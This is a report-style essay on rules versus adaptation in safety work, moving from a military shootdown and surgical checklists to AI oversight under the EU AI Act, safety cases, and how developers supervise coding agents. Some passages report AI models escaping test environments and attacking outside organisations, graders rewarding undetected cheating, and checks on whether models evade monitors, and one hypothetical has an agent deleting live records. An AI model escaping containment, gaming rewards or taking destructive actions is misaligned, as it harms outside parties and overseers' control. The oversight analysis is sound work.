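Practical drift explains some parts of the accident better than others. Leveson and her co-authors found that nobody had ever established a procedure for handing helicopters from one controller to another, so the AWACS crews had no written procedure to drift from and had adapted their practice for other aircraft as best they could. Leveson and her colleagues also reject Snook's suggestion that the handover was missing because a failed computer terminal had separated two controllers who normally sat together, since crews normally did without the handover even when the two sat side by side.

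The fighter pilots' conduct is even harder to describe as a locally sensible adaptation. The written orders required them to report an unidentified aircraft to an officer aboard the AWACS, who had the authority to stop them from attacking, but they did not report to him. *Operation Provide Comfort* (1997), the US General Accounting Office's review of the Air Force investigation, found evidence that the pilots knew of the requirement. About a week earlier, other F-15 pilots had initially ignored an instruction to break off an interception, and a senior officer had then repeated the requirement to all fighter pilots.

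Officials from the operation told GAO that the F-15 pilots had a discipline problem and that their rivalry with the F-16 pilots had become unusually intense. The officials saw no reason for the pilots to hurry, since slow helicopters posed no threat to the fighters. These officials had an interest in blaming the pilots rather than the operation's planning, but the rule was clear and was meant to slow down exactly this kind of encounter. If the pilots had waited, the officer would have had time to ask the controllers what they knew about the contact, although he might not have asked the right controller.

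Snook concludes that everyone behaved much as theory would predict, and he calls the shootdown a normal accident in a highly reliable organisation. That conclusion fits the radio frequency and the handover better than it fits the failure to report. The top-down model explains that failure well, since enforcing a known rule might have prevented the attack. It explains less well why the fighter pilots had never heard about the helicopters' exception, because the helicopter pilots had permission to enter early.

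The organisation responded with more rules. Dekker quotes Snook's description of documents several inches thick that headquarters in Europe sent out to guarantee that nothing like it would happen again. According to an article on OSHwiki, an online encyclopedia of workplace safety, tragedies in previously unregulated activities, including hill walking and canoeing, have led to the same reaction. Bisbey explains that in Snook's model such overcorrection restarts the cycle, because a longer procedure suits ordinary work even less well.

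The length of a rulebook is a poor guide to whether a new rule will help. One of the new rules, which commanders made within 24 hours of the shootdown, just added helicopter flight times to the daily schedule. This very short rule gave the fighter pilots information they needed and required almost nothing of them, so they had little reason to gradually stop following it.

### The surgical safety checklist

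Accident investigations begin with a failure, but studies of the surgical safety checklist also include operations that went well, so they are a better test of whether a written procedure makes people safer.

The World Health Organization's surgical checklist divides 19 items among three pauses: before anaesthesia, before the first incision and before the patient leaves the operating room. Staff confirm the patient's identity and the site of the operation, check that they have given any antibiotic in time, introduce themselves by name and role, discuss what might go wrong, and count the instruments and sponges. Some items are simple actions, but others, such as discussing the risks, can be useful or empty depending on how the team does them.

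*A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality in a Global Population* (Haynes et al., 2009) compared patients before and after eight hospitals in eight countries introduced the checklist. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach et al., 2014) made a similar comparison across 101 hospitals, all of which the province had encouraged to adopt a checklist.

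| | Haynes and colleagues | Urbach and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Patients or procedures before | 3,733 | 109,341 |
| Patients or procedures after | 3,955 | 106,370 |
| Deaths before and after | 1.5% and 0.8% | 0.71% and 0.65% (adjusted) |
| Complications before and after | 11.0% and 7.0% | 3.86% and 3.82% (adjusted) |
| Source of the data | Data collectors who followed patients in each hospital | Administrative health records |

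In the eight hospitals, the death rate fell by almost half. In Ontario, neither change was statistically significant. The Ontario estimate for deaths was compatible with anything from a reduction of about a fifth to a very slight increase, so it allows for a modest benefit but not one as large as the eight hospitals reported.

One explanation is that the earlier study overestimated the effect. It had no comparison group of hospitals without the checklist, so any other improvement at those hospitals during the same months would have looked like an effect of the checklist. The staff also knew that researchers were watching them. The study's death rates correspond to roughly 56 deaths before the checklist and 32 after, which are small numbers to support a claim about halving mortality.

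Another possible explanation is that Ontario's hospitals had less to gain, since many of their teams may already have been following the steps on the checklist. That probably accounts for part of the difference in deaths, but complications also fell in the richer hospitals that Haynes and colleagues studied, one of which was in Toronto. Differences in measurement may have contributed too, because administrative records miss many complications. Urbach and colleagues also compared only three months before adoption with three months after it, which may have been too soon for teams to change how they worked.

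Lucian Leape, a surgeon and patient safety researcher, offered a different explanation in an editorial published with the Ontario study. He thought the checklist had probably failed because many teams weren't really using it. Ontario's hospitals reported nearly complete compliance, but a nurse can tick every box while the surgeon is still washing his hands, so a completed form, like the mechanic's signature, doesn't prove that anyone did the checks.

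Leape may well be right, but his explanation can be used to dismiss any disappointing result by saying that staff didn't use the checklist properly. Testing his explanation requires someone to watch the operations and record what the teams do, independently of the completed forms. Haynes and colleagues measured some of this by tracking six safety steps. Teams completed all six for about 34 per cent of patients before the checklist was introduced and 57 per cent afterwards. Complications fell substantially even though teams still missed at least one step for more than four patients in ten.

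A study with a stronger design supports the view that the checklist can help. In *Effect of the World Health Organization Checklist on Patient Outcomes*, Haugen and colleagues (2015) introduced the checklist to surgical specialties at two Norwegian hospitals in random order, so that the specialties still waiting served as a comparison. Complications fell from 19.9 to 11.5 per cent. Deaths fell from 1.6 to 1.0 per cent, but this difference could easily have been due to chance.

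*The Surgical Safety Checklist and Patient Outcomes After Surgery* (Abbott and colleagues, 2018) combined 11 studies of about 453,000 patients. With a checklist, the odds of death were about 25 per cent lower and the odds of a complication about 27 per cent lower. Results varied widely between studies, so these averages are a poor guide to what a particular hospital should expect. The review also included the researchers' own data from 27 countries, in which patients treated with a checklist were about half as likely to die but had just as many complications. The checklist might have helped staff to rescue patients after something went wrong, or the hospitals that used it may have been better at this anyway.

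The average benefit supports the top-down view that a standard list written by experts can improve the work of highly trained people. The bottom-up model would predict the variation, since the same list could start a useful conversation in one operating room and produce only paperwork in another. The eight hospitals adjusted the list to fit the way they already worked, and some had to change where and when staff gave antibiotics. The benefit may have come from the combination of fixed items and local adjustment, but the study cannot separate their effects.

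### When to hold to a rule and when to adapt it

*Approaches to Safety* distinguishes three broad ways of managing risk (ultra-adaptive, high reliability and ultra-safe) and argues that each can be improved in its own way. The boundaries are not sharp, and a single organisation may need different approaches for different tasks. The cases here suggest some features of the work that should affect the choice of approach.

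How strict a rule should be depends partly on whether waiting is safe. The F-15 pilots could have circled safely for several minutes, so a rule requiring them to ask before firing would have added very little risk. The Swissair pilots had a fire on board, and every minute they spent on the checklist increased the danger. Strict rules suit irreversible actions that can wait. When delay is dangerous, people need the skill and authority to act before they have finished the procedure.

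Another factor is whether people who depend on one another would notice a departure from the rules. Carrier crews worked closely together on one ship, so they had a good chance of noticing when a colleague did something differently. The helicopter and fighter pilots had different radios and separate chains of command, and each group had to rely on what it had been told about the other. Close dependence alone doesn't require detailed written rules, but people who can't observe one another and have no quick way to ask do need them, because even a clumsy rule lets them predict what the others will do.

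Fixed rules also suit steps that take little effort and guard against a known hazard, such as counting sponges before closing a wound. A surgeon gains almost nothing by skipping the count, which is meant to test her confidence that nothing is missing. Adaptation is more useful when the problem is new, or when the rule assumes time and equipment that people don't have. Stricter enforcement would leave the aircraft mechanics with the same missing parts and a stronger reason to hide how they coped.

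People's motives for departing from a rule also matter. A mechanic who improvises to get an aircraft away on time and a fighter pilot who wants to shoot down an enemy before a rival does may both believe they are using expert judgement. Where the rewards for departing from a rule have nothing to do with safety, it makes sense to require a second person to agree to the departure.

Whichever approach an organisation takes, people whose safety depends on a rule need to know when someone departs from it. The helicopter crews had a good reason to enter the zone early, and their exception would have been much less dangerous if someone had told the fighter squadrons about it.

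## The case for formal oversight of AI

The commander of the operation over Iraq assumed that every fighter squadron was getting the helicopters' schedules. People who favour formal oversight of AI want to prevent mistakes like this by making each check somebody's job. If a hospital buys an AI tool that looks for bleeding in brain scans, its doctors may assume that the manufacturer counts the tool's mistakes, while the manufacturer assumes that the doctors will report them. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, argue that oversight doesn't arise by accident, so an organisation has to assign it to particular people and train them. Anyone investigating a missed bleed can then ask whether the person responsible did the check, and whether she had the time and authority to do it.

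Written checks also let outsiders compare companies. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), an American policy proposal, criticizes the lack of a common scale for measuring AI hazards. Nuclear facilities fall into hazard categories, each with its own required safeguards, but AI developers decide for themselves which models are dangerous and how much protection is enough. The proposal would have government agencies set a hazard scale and test it against real incidents.

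OpenAI has called for international standards with shared definitions of high-quality evidence, according to BusinessToday's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks*. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to form a standards body by early 2027. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) is more cautious about fixing standards early. In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), AISI says that AI progress has outpaced several oversight practices. It wants to work out best practice with developers first, which could later inform formal standards.

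Recent events give some support to the argument that companies under commercial pressure need binding rules. *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn't Doing Enough About Security*, a New York Times report carried by DT Next, describes two OpenAI employees who warned executives that the company was not monitoring its newest models properly during testing. The executives reportedly answered that the tests had to move as quickly as possible to release the models on time. Models from the company later broke out of their test environments and attacked other organisations. The employees spoke anonymously, and a spokesman said OpenAI took all such concerns seriously. If the report is right, the executives were free to put the release date ahead of the warning, and did so. A rule that halts testing until someone has dealt with the warning would remove that choice, at least until the executives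 changed the rule. If the rule also binds competitors, a careful company falls less far behind them by obeying it.

No safety rule can list every event in advance, but advocates of formal oversight reply that it doesn't have to. Some AI rules work like the connectors shaped to fit only the right wires. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI explains that it now trains its most capable ("frontier") models without live internet access. If the isolation holds, the models cannot attack any outside website during training, even in ways nobody has thought of. Because this protection depends on the isolation, OpenAI also tests it by having teams of its strongest models try to get out.

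### What the EU AI Act fixes in advance

The European Union's AI Act reserves most of its oversight duties for "high-risk" systems. Some count as high-risk because of their use, such as selecting job applicants or judging whether people are creditworthy. Others are safety components of products, such as lifts, that already have their own safety laws. The Act divides the duties between the provider, which develops a system and puts it on the market, and the deployer, which uses it.

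The duties for the listed uses were due to apply from August 2026. An amendment that entered into force on 27 July 2026 moved that date to 2 December 2027 and the date for AI in regulated products to 2 August 2028. The duties have not yet taken effect, so any claim about how well they work is a prediction.

Article 3 defines a system's intended purpose as the use the provider intends, "including the specific context and conditions of use". The provider states these in its instructions, sales material and technical documents. Reasonably foreseeable misuse is any use outside that purpose that could result from predictable human behaviour or interaction with other systems.

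Article 9 builds on both definitions. It requires the provider to manage risks throughout the system's life. The provider must identify known and foreseeable risks, evaluate them under intended use and foreseeable misuse, evaluate any others that later monitoring reveals, and reduce the risks until what remains is acceptable. It must also test the system against metrics and thresholds it defined beforehand.

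The law sets the steps, but the provider supplies nearly all the content, including the purpose, the thresholds and the first judgement of what is acceptable. If the provider of software that ranks job applicants writes that a recruiter will read every application, a recruiter who reads only the top twenty is misusing the software. A provider has some incentive to describe the purpose narrowly, because more of what customers do then counts as misuse. The rule on foreseeable misuse limits this advantage, since it is easy to predict that a busy recruiter will stop reading.

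Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires the provider to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively, building some measures into the product and specifying others for the deployer to carry out. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, notice anomalies, interpret the output, stay aware of their own tendency to over-rely on it, override it and stop the system. The Act lists these abilities in advance but leaves overseers to decide "in any particular situation" whether to disregard the output, and Suchman would have little reason to object to that division.

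Article 14 sets a more specific procedure for systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical features. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, although the law allows exceptions for police and border authorities. The two people still have to judge for themselves what counts as confirmation.

Under Article 26, the deployer must follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must monitor the system and keep its automatic logs for at least six months. If it has reason to think that using the system as instructed creates a risk, it must inform the provider and the authorities and suspend use. Otherwise the deployer may organise its own staff and resources. The article does not limit how many applicants one overseer may have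 to handle in an hour.

Article 72 requires the provider to collect and analyse data on the system's performance for as long as it is in use, following a plan written in advance. Much of this data has to come from deployers, and the provider largely chooses what to collect. Article 73, on serious incidents, leaves less room. The provider must report an incident as soon as it finds that the system probably caused it, and there are fixed limits after it becomes aware of the incident:

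| Serious incident | Latest report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a widespread infringement | 2 days |
| A death | 10 days |
| Other serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights law | 15 days |

These deadlines are precise, but someone first has to connect the harm to the system. People ask questions after an unexpected death in a hospital, but an applicant whom the software wrongly ranked last may never learn of the error.

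Article 73 also protects the evidence by requiring the provider to inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect later findings about the cause. The accounting clerks K and R had no such restriction when they completed their file.

### Turning the law into engineering work

A developer can't build "appropriate human oversight" directly from the text of an article of the Act. *Engaged AI Governance* (Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos, 2026) followed a start-up as it worked out what the Act would mean for its software. The company makes AI products for training and guiding industrial workers, and employs about ten people in development and related roles. Its products were not high-risk, but its leaders wanted to prepare in case later ones were.

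The company already held a certificate under ISO 42001, an international standard for managing AI. This certified that the organisation had processes for governing AI, whereas the Act regulates each system, for example by requiring it to log certain events. The certificate therefore did not tell the developers what to build. Getting from the law to a list of tasks took five steps:

1. The researchers picked out Articles 9 to 15, 50 and 72 and one annex as the parts most relevant to developers. They set aside duties that mainly concern management or outside verification.
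2. They condensed these provisions into 14 requirements under six headings, such as data governance and risk management. Legal scholars had earlier helped Jarvers with ambiguous passages.
3. In two meetings with the chief technology officer, they adapted the requirements to the company's work.
4. At a workshop, three groups of staff took two headings each. They wrote down what they already did, what the product needed and how they might meet each requirement.
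5. The groups ranked the resulting proposals by impact and effort, and the researchers then followed the implementation of three requirements.

Some requirements matched what the developers already wanted to do, and others described what they were doing anyway. They saw the rest as administrative overhead. They prioritized requirements that would help users or make their own work easier, and regarded those meant for verification as box-ticking.

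The developers' view is understandable, since a record kept for a future inspector helps neither them nor their customers today. But an inspector who wasn't there depends on such records. The programmers at Foss Electric took to their bug form because they needed it themselves. If someone outside the company needs a record, its developers have to be persuaded or compelled to keep a good one.

Jarvers was both a researcher and the company's AI governance officer. This gave him access that outsiders rarely get, but also a stake in the outcome, which an outside co-facilitator and academic supervision only partly offset. The case covers one small firm preparing voluntarily, so it can't show how a company would behave under a legal deadline. It does show how much interpretation came before the engineering, even at a company with a governance officer and a certificate. A firm without either would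 probably find the work harder.

### Specifying effective oversight

Article 14 requires effective oversight but provides no measure of effectiveness. Gaube and her co-authors, 20 researchers in fields including computer science, psychology, philosophy and law, tried to make the idea more concrete after a seminar in 2025. They define oversight as effective if it makes harm from the system less likely and less severe, and distinguish three increasingly demanding ways to achieve this:

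- In a handover, a person takes control when the AI fails or reaches the limit of its competence.
- In error detection, she identifies a bad output and decides whether to override it.
- In synergy, she corrects the AI when it is wrong and relies on it when it is right, until the two together do better than either would alone.

The framework separates a task from its oversight. In the task layer of its main example, an emergency doctor or radiologist examines a head scan with an AI tool that highlights suspicious areas and estimates the probability of bleeding. In the oversight layer, a senior radiologist audits the diagnoses, and a clinical safety officer watches for drift, a gradual change in the tool's performance.

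Gaube and colleagues then divide the oversight layer by what each person can change. A radiologist working in real time can correct one patient's report. A system designer who looks at many cases can have the tool retrained, and a compliance officer can insist on retraining if patient reports show a problem. The radiologist might correct the same error every day without realising that the designer has never heard of it, so somebody has to be responsible for reporting it to the designer.

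The framework is most useful for covering conditions that aren't apparent from a job title, such as how much time staff have to review the tool's outputs and how front-line radiologists reach a senior colleague. An overseer also needs to recognize when she should act and have enough control to do so. Gaube and her colleagues warn that poorly designed oversight can leave people responsible for harm they have no power to prevent. A hospital that worked through these points might find that the overseer it appointed has no time for the work.

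The framework draws on earlier research and expert discussion, so it is better evidence of what to look for than of how much harm a hospital would avoid. Its definition of effectiveness is also hard to apply. To measure a reduction in missed bleeds, the hospital would need to know how many it would have missed without oversight, and it can't learn that from the cases its overseers corrected.

### A safety case worked through

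The AI Act's high-risk duties depend on a system's purpose, so they fit poorly with a general-purpose model that customers can use for almost anything. The EU has a separate code of practice for such models. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework to explain how its practices align with that code and with a Californian law. A safety case requires more, because the developer has to argue that the system is safe enough instead of showing that it has completed a list of checks.

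*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries used safety cases before AI developers did. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) discusses how developers could use them for the most capable models. A developer might argue, for example, that a system isn't capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and cite capability tests as evidence.

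Imagine a developer that wants to offer a model through an online service. It claims that the model could not carry out a serious attack on a power company's network, even if a customer tried to make it do so. A simplified argument might run as follows:

| Step in the argument | Evidence | Assumption about the setting |
|---|---|---|
| An attacker must find a way in and then take control of equipment | Experts' analysis of past attacks | Real networks offer no easier route |
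| A model able to do this could also break into a simpler practice network | Experts' comparison of the two networks | Real networks are at least as well defended as the practice one |
| The model can't break into the practice network | 60 attempts without a success | Customers won't have better tools or many more attempts than the testers |
| The model will remain unable to do so | The developer's control of the service | Nobody retrains the model or connects it to a more capable system |

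If the model could attack the real network, it could break into the practice network. It can't break into the practice network, so it can't attack the real one. The logic is sound, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to dispute a step or an assumption. A sceptical reviewer can then name the one she doubts, which is much harder when she is told only that the model passed its safety tests.

The assumption about the number of attempts is easy to overlook. Suppose the model has a 1 per cent chance of success on each independent attempt. It would fail 60 times in a row more than half the time (0.99⁶⁰ ≈ 0.55). A customer who could make 300 attempts would have about a 95 per cent chance of at least one success (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95). So 60 failures in a row give much stronger support for releasing the model through a service that strictly limits attempts than through one that doesn't.

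Once a model can break into the practice network, its developer can no longer argue that the model is incapable of such an attack. The developer has to show instead that its safeguards would prevent one. Those safeguards may have to work before release as well, because a model can do damage during training.

### OpenAI's safety cases for training

On 28 September 2026, after its agents' attacks on outside organisations, OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. The company believes developers should have to prepare structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. In reinforcement learning, a grader rewards a model's successful attempts at tasks, but it can also reward cheating it doesn't detect. OpenAI calls full safety cases "an aspirational north star" for this documentation. It admits that they will be hard to make as rigorous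 as those in aviation or nuclear power, because new complexity emerges with each new level of capability.

The guidelines cover training, containment of the model and live monitoring. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes a proposal to store records of what agents do in a form that nobody can alter later. Investigators would then have a record that staff could not fill in afterwards, unlike K and R's payment file.

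Bu Shuqing (卜淑情), in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, explains how the approval process is meant to work. A colleague writes a dissent report, looking for holes in the safety case and independently estimating the risk, and the training team has to respond. Senior leaders, including the head of research or a vice-president, the head of safety and the chief scientist, then review the case, and any one of them can veto the run. If nobody acknowledges a priority alert in time, the run pauses automatically. If someone discovers a problem that could invalidate the safety case, such as a new security flaw, a plan to pause all affected runs takes effect immediately.

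The automatic pause is a script in Schmidt's sense, since it works even if everyone is busy or reluctant to act. The dissent report depends on a colleague's judgement, and gives her a reason to look for problems that the training team missed. Under these guidelines, the two employees who reportedly warned executives about monitoring might have had a formal way to make the training team answer them, but they still could not have stopped the run. Mowshowitz would also give vetoes to the board and technical staff, so that no single level of management holds them all. He worries about relying on a list of risks, and doubts that even full compliance would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system.

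The September guidelines applied only to reinforcement learning, not to the use of a finished model. OpenAI had gone further by 18 November, when *Managing frontier AI risk* described safety cases as one of its new processes. A model now needs a safety review before it moves from research to internal use, and another before public release. OpenAI also monitors every internal use in which a model has access to tools.

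Outsiders have begun to examine some of the claims. According to Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, OpenAI signed agreements with four independent assessors on 16 November, and their work is meant to complement its safety cases. One of them, Apollo Research, will have six people working within the company for four months to assess four claims:

- Training did not reward models for working against their developers' intentions.
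- Demanding tests do not bring out such behaviour.
- Models have not attempted it during internal use.
- Monitors could detect the reasoning behind it.

These claims are specific enough that an assessor could find one of them false. OpenAI can't suppress a finding just because it is unfavourable, but it can ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including the evidence for a conclusion. Apollo may publish what it learns from conversations with employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may tell readers so. Mowshowitz argues that the arrangement falls short of an earlier promise by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to give assessors the same access as employees. Readers of Apollo's reports should at least be able to see some of the gaps, which readers of a company's own safety case often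 can't.

### Who is responsible for the context

The AI Act, the oversight framework and the definition of a safety case all refer to a system's context of use. The Act includes conditions of use in the intended purpose, and Article 14 requires oversight measures to suit that context. Gaube and her colleagues count it among the sources of risk. A safety case supports a system only in the setting the case describes. All three are consistent with much of Suchman's argument, because they don't treat a system as equally safe everywhere. They also leave people much to work out on the spot, and under Article 26 most of that work falls to the deployer.

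This makes sense because an employer knows how many applications its recruiters handle and what they do when they fall behind, while the software's provider can only guess. The forklift driver at Repro Equipment had the same advantage over whoever set up the cards.

But an overseer needs more than local knowledge. Xie and Cullen (2025), in *Beyond Procedural Compliance*, argue that regulations assume people are already capable of overseeing AI and offer no systematic way to develop that ability. Their paper is conceptual and reports no data. The criticism is also slightly unfair to Article 26, which requires competence and training, but Article 26 does not specify what training would be enough, and a small employer may have nobody who can judge whether its training is adequate.

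The deployer also knows little about how the provider built and tested the system, and the provider knows little about the workplace. A similar split let the misunderstanding at Suchman's photocopier, the "garden path", go unnoticed. The Act is meant to combine the two kinds of knowledge by having instructions go to the deployer, and monitoring data and incident reports go back to the provider.

This exchange is easier when one organisation is both provider and deployer. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company found failures during internal use that its earlier tests had missed. The company paused access and used what it learned to build new tests and better monitoring. An employer that buys its software from another company can't do this alone.

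Article 26 obliges the deployer to report a risk only when it has reason to suspect one. A recruiter who sees an excellent candidate near the bottom of the list has such a reason, and the Act then provides a way to correct the problem. If the software keeps ranking good candidates too low but the recruiter is happy with the ones at the top, she has no reason to contact the provider. The provider's monitoring may also miss the problem if its data show only that the recruiter filled the job. The Act's reference to context answers Suchman's objection in the first case. In the second, it makes the employer responsible for an error that neither the employer nor the provider can see.

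## What human overseers of AI can see and do

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires that a recruiter be able to override software that ranks candidates, but a recruiter who is happy with the candidates at the top of her list has no reason to do so. Whether overseers notice a mistake depends on how much of the system's activity they can see and how much time they have to think about it.

Suchman's photocopier study showed that a careful person can miss an error when everything she sees fits the correct procedure. Applying that finding to AI oversight takes several steps, only some of which are supported by evidence about AI.

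| Premise | Main evidence | Is the evidence about AI? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. No instruction states everything its use depends on, so whoever follows it has to interpret it | Garfinkel's exercises and Suchman's studies of instructions | No |
| 2. To judge whether someone has interpreted an instruction correctly, an observer needs to know the circumstances, including what the person meant to do | The photocopier tapes | Only about a 1980s help system |
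| 3. An overseer of an AI system sees only some of the relevant circumstances | Research on agents that write code or operate software | Yes |
| 4. She will therefore sometimes approve a wrong action that looks right | An inference from 2 and 3 | No direct test |
| 5. She often lacks the time or attention to look further | Surveys, usage records and studies of people doing oversight | Yes |
| 6. A plan the system declares in advance is an unreliable guide to what it will do | Experiments with language models | Yes |

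If all six hold, a rule that requires a person to oversee an AI system can't guarantee that she will catch its serious mistakes. She might still catch many of them, so the argument doesn't show that oversight is useless.

The comparison between the copier and a human overseer is the easiest step in the argument to challenge. The copier's program could only compare its sensor readings with stored conditions, whereas a person can open the files a system has changed, ask it a question or phone a colleague. An AI agent, a system that carries out tasks with software tools, also leaves a written record of much of what it does, while the copier kept no record of its users' conversation. So an overseer is limited more often by what her screen displays and what she has time to open than by what the equipment can detect. The argument therefore depends heavily on the claim about time and attention,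 which researchers can test.

### The overseer in the machine's place

Suchman's four-column transcript separated the copier users' actions that the machine couldn't detect from the few it could. The overseer of an AI agent is in the machine's position, because she receives only traces of what the agent did. This application of the columns is original to this report, and nobody has tested it.

Imagine a developer who asks a coding agent to delete duplicate customer records from a test database.

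| What the overseer does not see | What she sees | What the agent receives | Her reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent finds two database addresses in a settings file and takes the first for the test copy | A request to read the settings file | Approval | Reading a file does no harm |
| It writes a script for the first address, which is the live database | A request to run the script | Approval | She asked it to delete duplicates |
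| The script deletes 412 live records | A message that the agent has removed 412 duplicates | A new task | The job is done |

This is a garden path. The mistake occurs in the first row, and everything the developer sees afterwards fits the job she had in mind. The agent receives her approval without her reasons, so it may treat her "yes" as confirmation that it chose the right database.

The developer can also raise a false alarm. If the agent deletes a temporary folder that it created a minute earlier, the developer may see only the deletion and stop the agent.

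Unlike the copier users' conversation, the facts in the first column are often available. The developer could have opened the script and read the address. A better request would show the address and label the database as live, which would move that information into the column she sees. But whoever designs the request has to foresee that the address will matter, and the next mistake may involve something else. Denying the agent the password to the live database would protect the records regardless of what the agent misunderstood.

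In *Securing Computer-Use Agents*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) survey research on agents that operate browsers, files and other software. They point out that relevant parts of the software's state may be hidden or out of date when an agent acts, so the agent's view is partial too. They also distinguish where a failure becomes visible from where somebody made it possible. In the example, the failure might become visible when a customer complains, but it became possible when someone gave the agent access to both databases. The agent's requests come between these two events, so an overseer who watches only the requests may see neither.

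### Three critics of human oversight

In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2022), Ben Green of the University of Michigan surveyed 41 policies that prescribe human oversight of government algorithms. He argues that these policies assume people can oversee algorithmic decisions effectively, although the evidence suggests that people can't do what the policies ask of them.

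Green argues that a policy of this kind can be worse than useless. An agency that wants to use a questionable algorithm can answer critics by pointing out that a person makes the final decision, which gives the public a false sense of security and helps the agency and the vendor avoid responsibility. Green would require the agency, before adopting an algorithm, to justify using one at all, produce evidence that the proposed oversight works, and submit both to public review.

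A survey of policies shows what governments require, but it can't measure how well overseers did under each policy. Much of the research on people's ability to oversee algorithms concerns staff who receive a score or a recommendation, which is a different task from supervising an agent over many steps. Green's remedy allows for both problems because it calls for evidence about the particular kind of oversight an agency proposes. Workload is also part of the difficulty. In the Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025), Green says that staff who review decisions such as banning a Gmail account have many cases and a tight schedule.

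In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish compares the human overseer of a failed system to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. A person in a moral crumple zone takes the blame for a system she had little control over, which protects the reputation of the system and its makers.

One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A relief valve stuck open, but a control room light led the operators to believe it had closed, because the light showed the command sent to the valve rather than the valve's position. Much of the blame fell on the operators. Elish's cases show that an organisation can name a responsible person without giving that person the information they need. She chose well-known accidents, so her cases can't show how often overseers are blamed unfairly.

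Suchman later applied her argument about instructions to human control of autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human action. The laws of war require soldiers to distinguish civilians from combatants. At a United Nations meeting of experts in 2016, she argued that this rule presupposes an ability to make sense of a situation that nobody can specify fully in advance.

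In *Human–Machine Autonomies* (2016), Suchman and Jutta Weber treat autonomy as a result of how people and machines are arranged together, rather than something either has alone. If they are right, giving an officer the final say is not enough to establish human control, because she may have thirty seconds to approve a target that software selected from images she never saw.

Suchman's *Algorithmic Warfare and the Reinvention of Accuracy* (2020) distinguishes between whether a weapon hits its designated target and whether its operators were right to designate that target. The distinction matters well beyond weapons, because an overseer who checks only how accurately a system applies its categories will never learn that the categories were wrong.

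There are two problems with using this work to argue for human control. First, many current systems learn from examples instead of following a written definition of a combatant, so the impossibility of writing a complete definition doesn't settle what they can do. That depends partly on how reliably they handle situations unlike their examples. Second, people make these mistakes too. The F-15 pilots over Iraq had trained judgement and flew past the helicopters, but still mistook them for Iraqi aircraft.

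### How developers supervise coding agents

Software developers are convenient to study because they now oversee AI agents as part of their daily work. Anthropic reports that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, spend an average of 20 hours a week with it.

Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers, 12 of whom worked for the same large technology company as the researchers. To oversee an agent, the developers set limits before it started, planned the task with it, watched it work, and reviewed the result. The first two happen before the agent has done anything, so a law based on the assumption that overseers only check outputs misses much of what they do.

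The developers found agent-written code hard to review, and some treated passing tests as a guarantee that the code was correct. But a test detects only what its author thought to test for, so broken code can pass every test, much as one sheet in the copier's handler satisfied a check meant for a whole document. Dhanorkar and her co-authors conclude that developers aim for efficient rather than perfect oversight. That's probably sensible for most code, but to decide how much checking is enough, a developer has to guess how serious an error she hasn't seen might be.

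An agent can also do harm that never appears in its code, such as reading a password or deleting a file while writing a flawless program. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers about how they review an agent's code and approve its actions. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61 per cent often approved at least one type of action without looking closely.

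That figure may overstate the problem. It would include someone who approves requests to read files without checking them but studies every deletion, which might be a reasonable habit. The sample also isn't representative. The researchers discarded nearly two-thirds of the 583 submissions, mostly because people had answered too quickly, and relied on self-reports from the rest. Still, the survey is good evidence that a company can't assume people who review code carefully also supervise actions carefully.

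Developers who knew of security or privacy incidents, or of worrying practices, approved actions without close review more often than those who didn't. Wu and colleagues can't tell why from a single survey. Perhaps heavy users both hear about more incidents and get more tired of approving actions.

Anthropic's records from early 2026 don't rely on people's own accounts. According to Blockchain News, new users let Claude Code act without any approvals in about 20 per cent of sessions, while people who had used it for 750 sessions did so in over 40 per cent. But the experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for new users.

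Experienced users may have switched from approving each step to watching the work and stepping in when it goes wrong. There are other possible explanations. The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a reproduction of Anthropic's text, notes that manual approval is the default setting, so part of the change may come from users adjusting the product to their taste. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* mentions that experienced users may set more ambitious tasks, which could give them more to interrupt. And people who stay for 750 sessions may have been more trusting than average from the start.

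The interruption rate also doesn't separate good interruptions from false alarms. A user who stops the agent must have noticed something that looked wrong. The developer with the customer database noticed nothing, so her turn would have appeared in the statistics as uninterrupted, just as it would have if the agent had chosen the right database.

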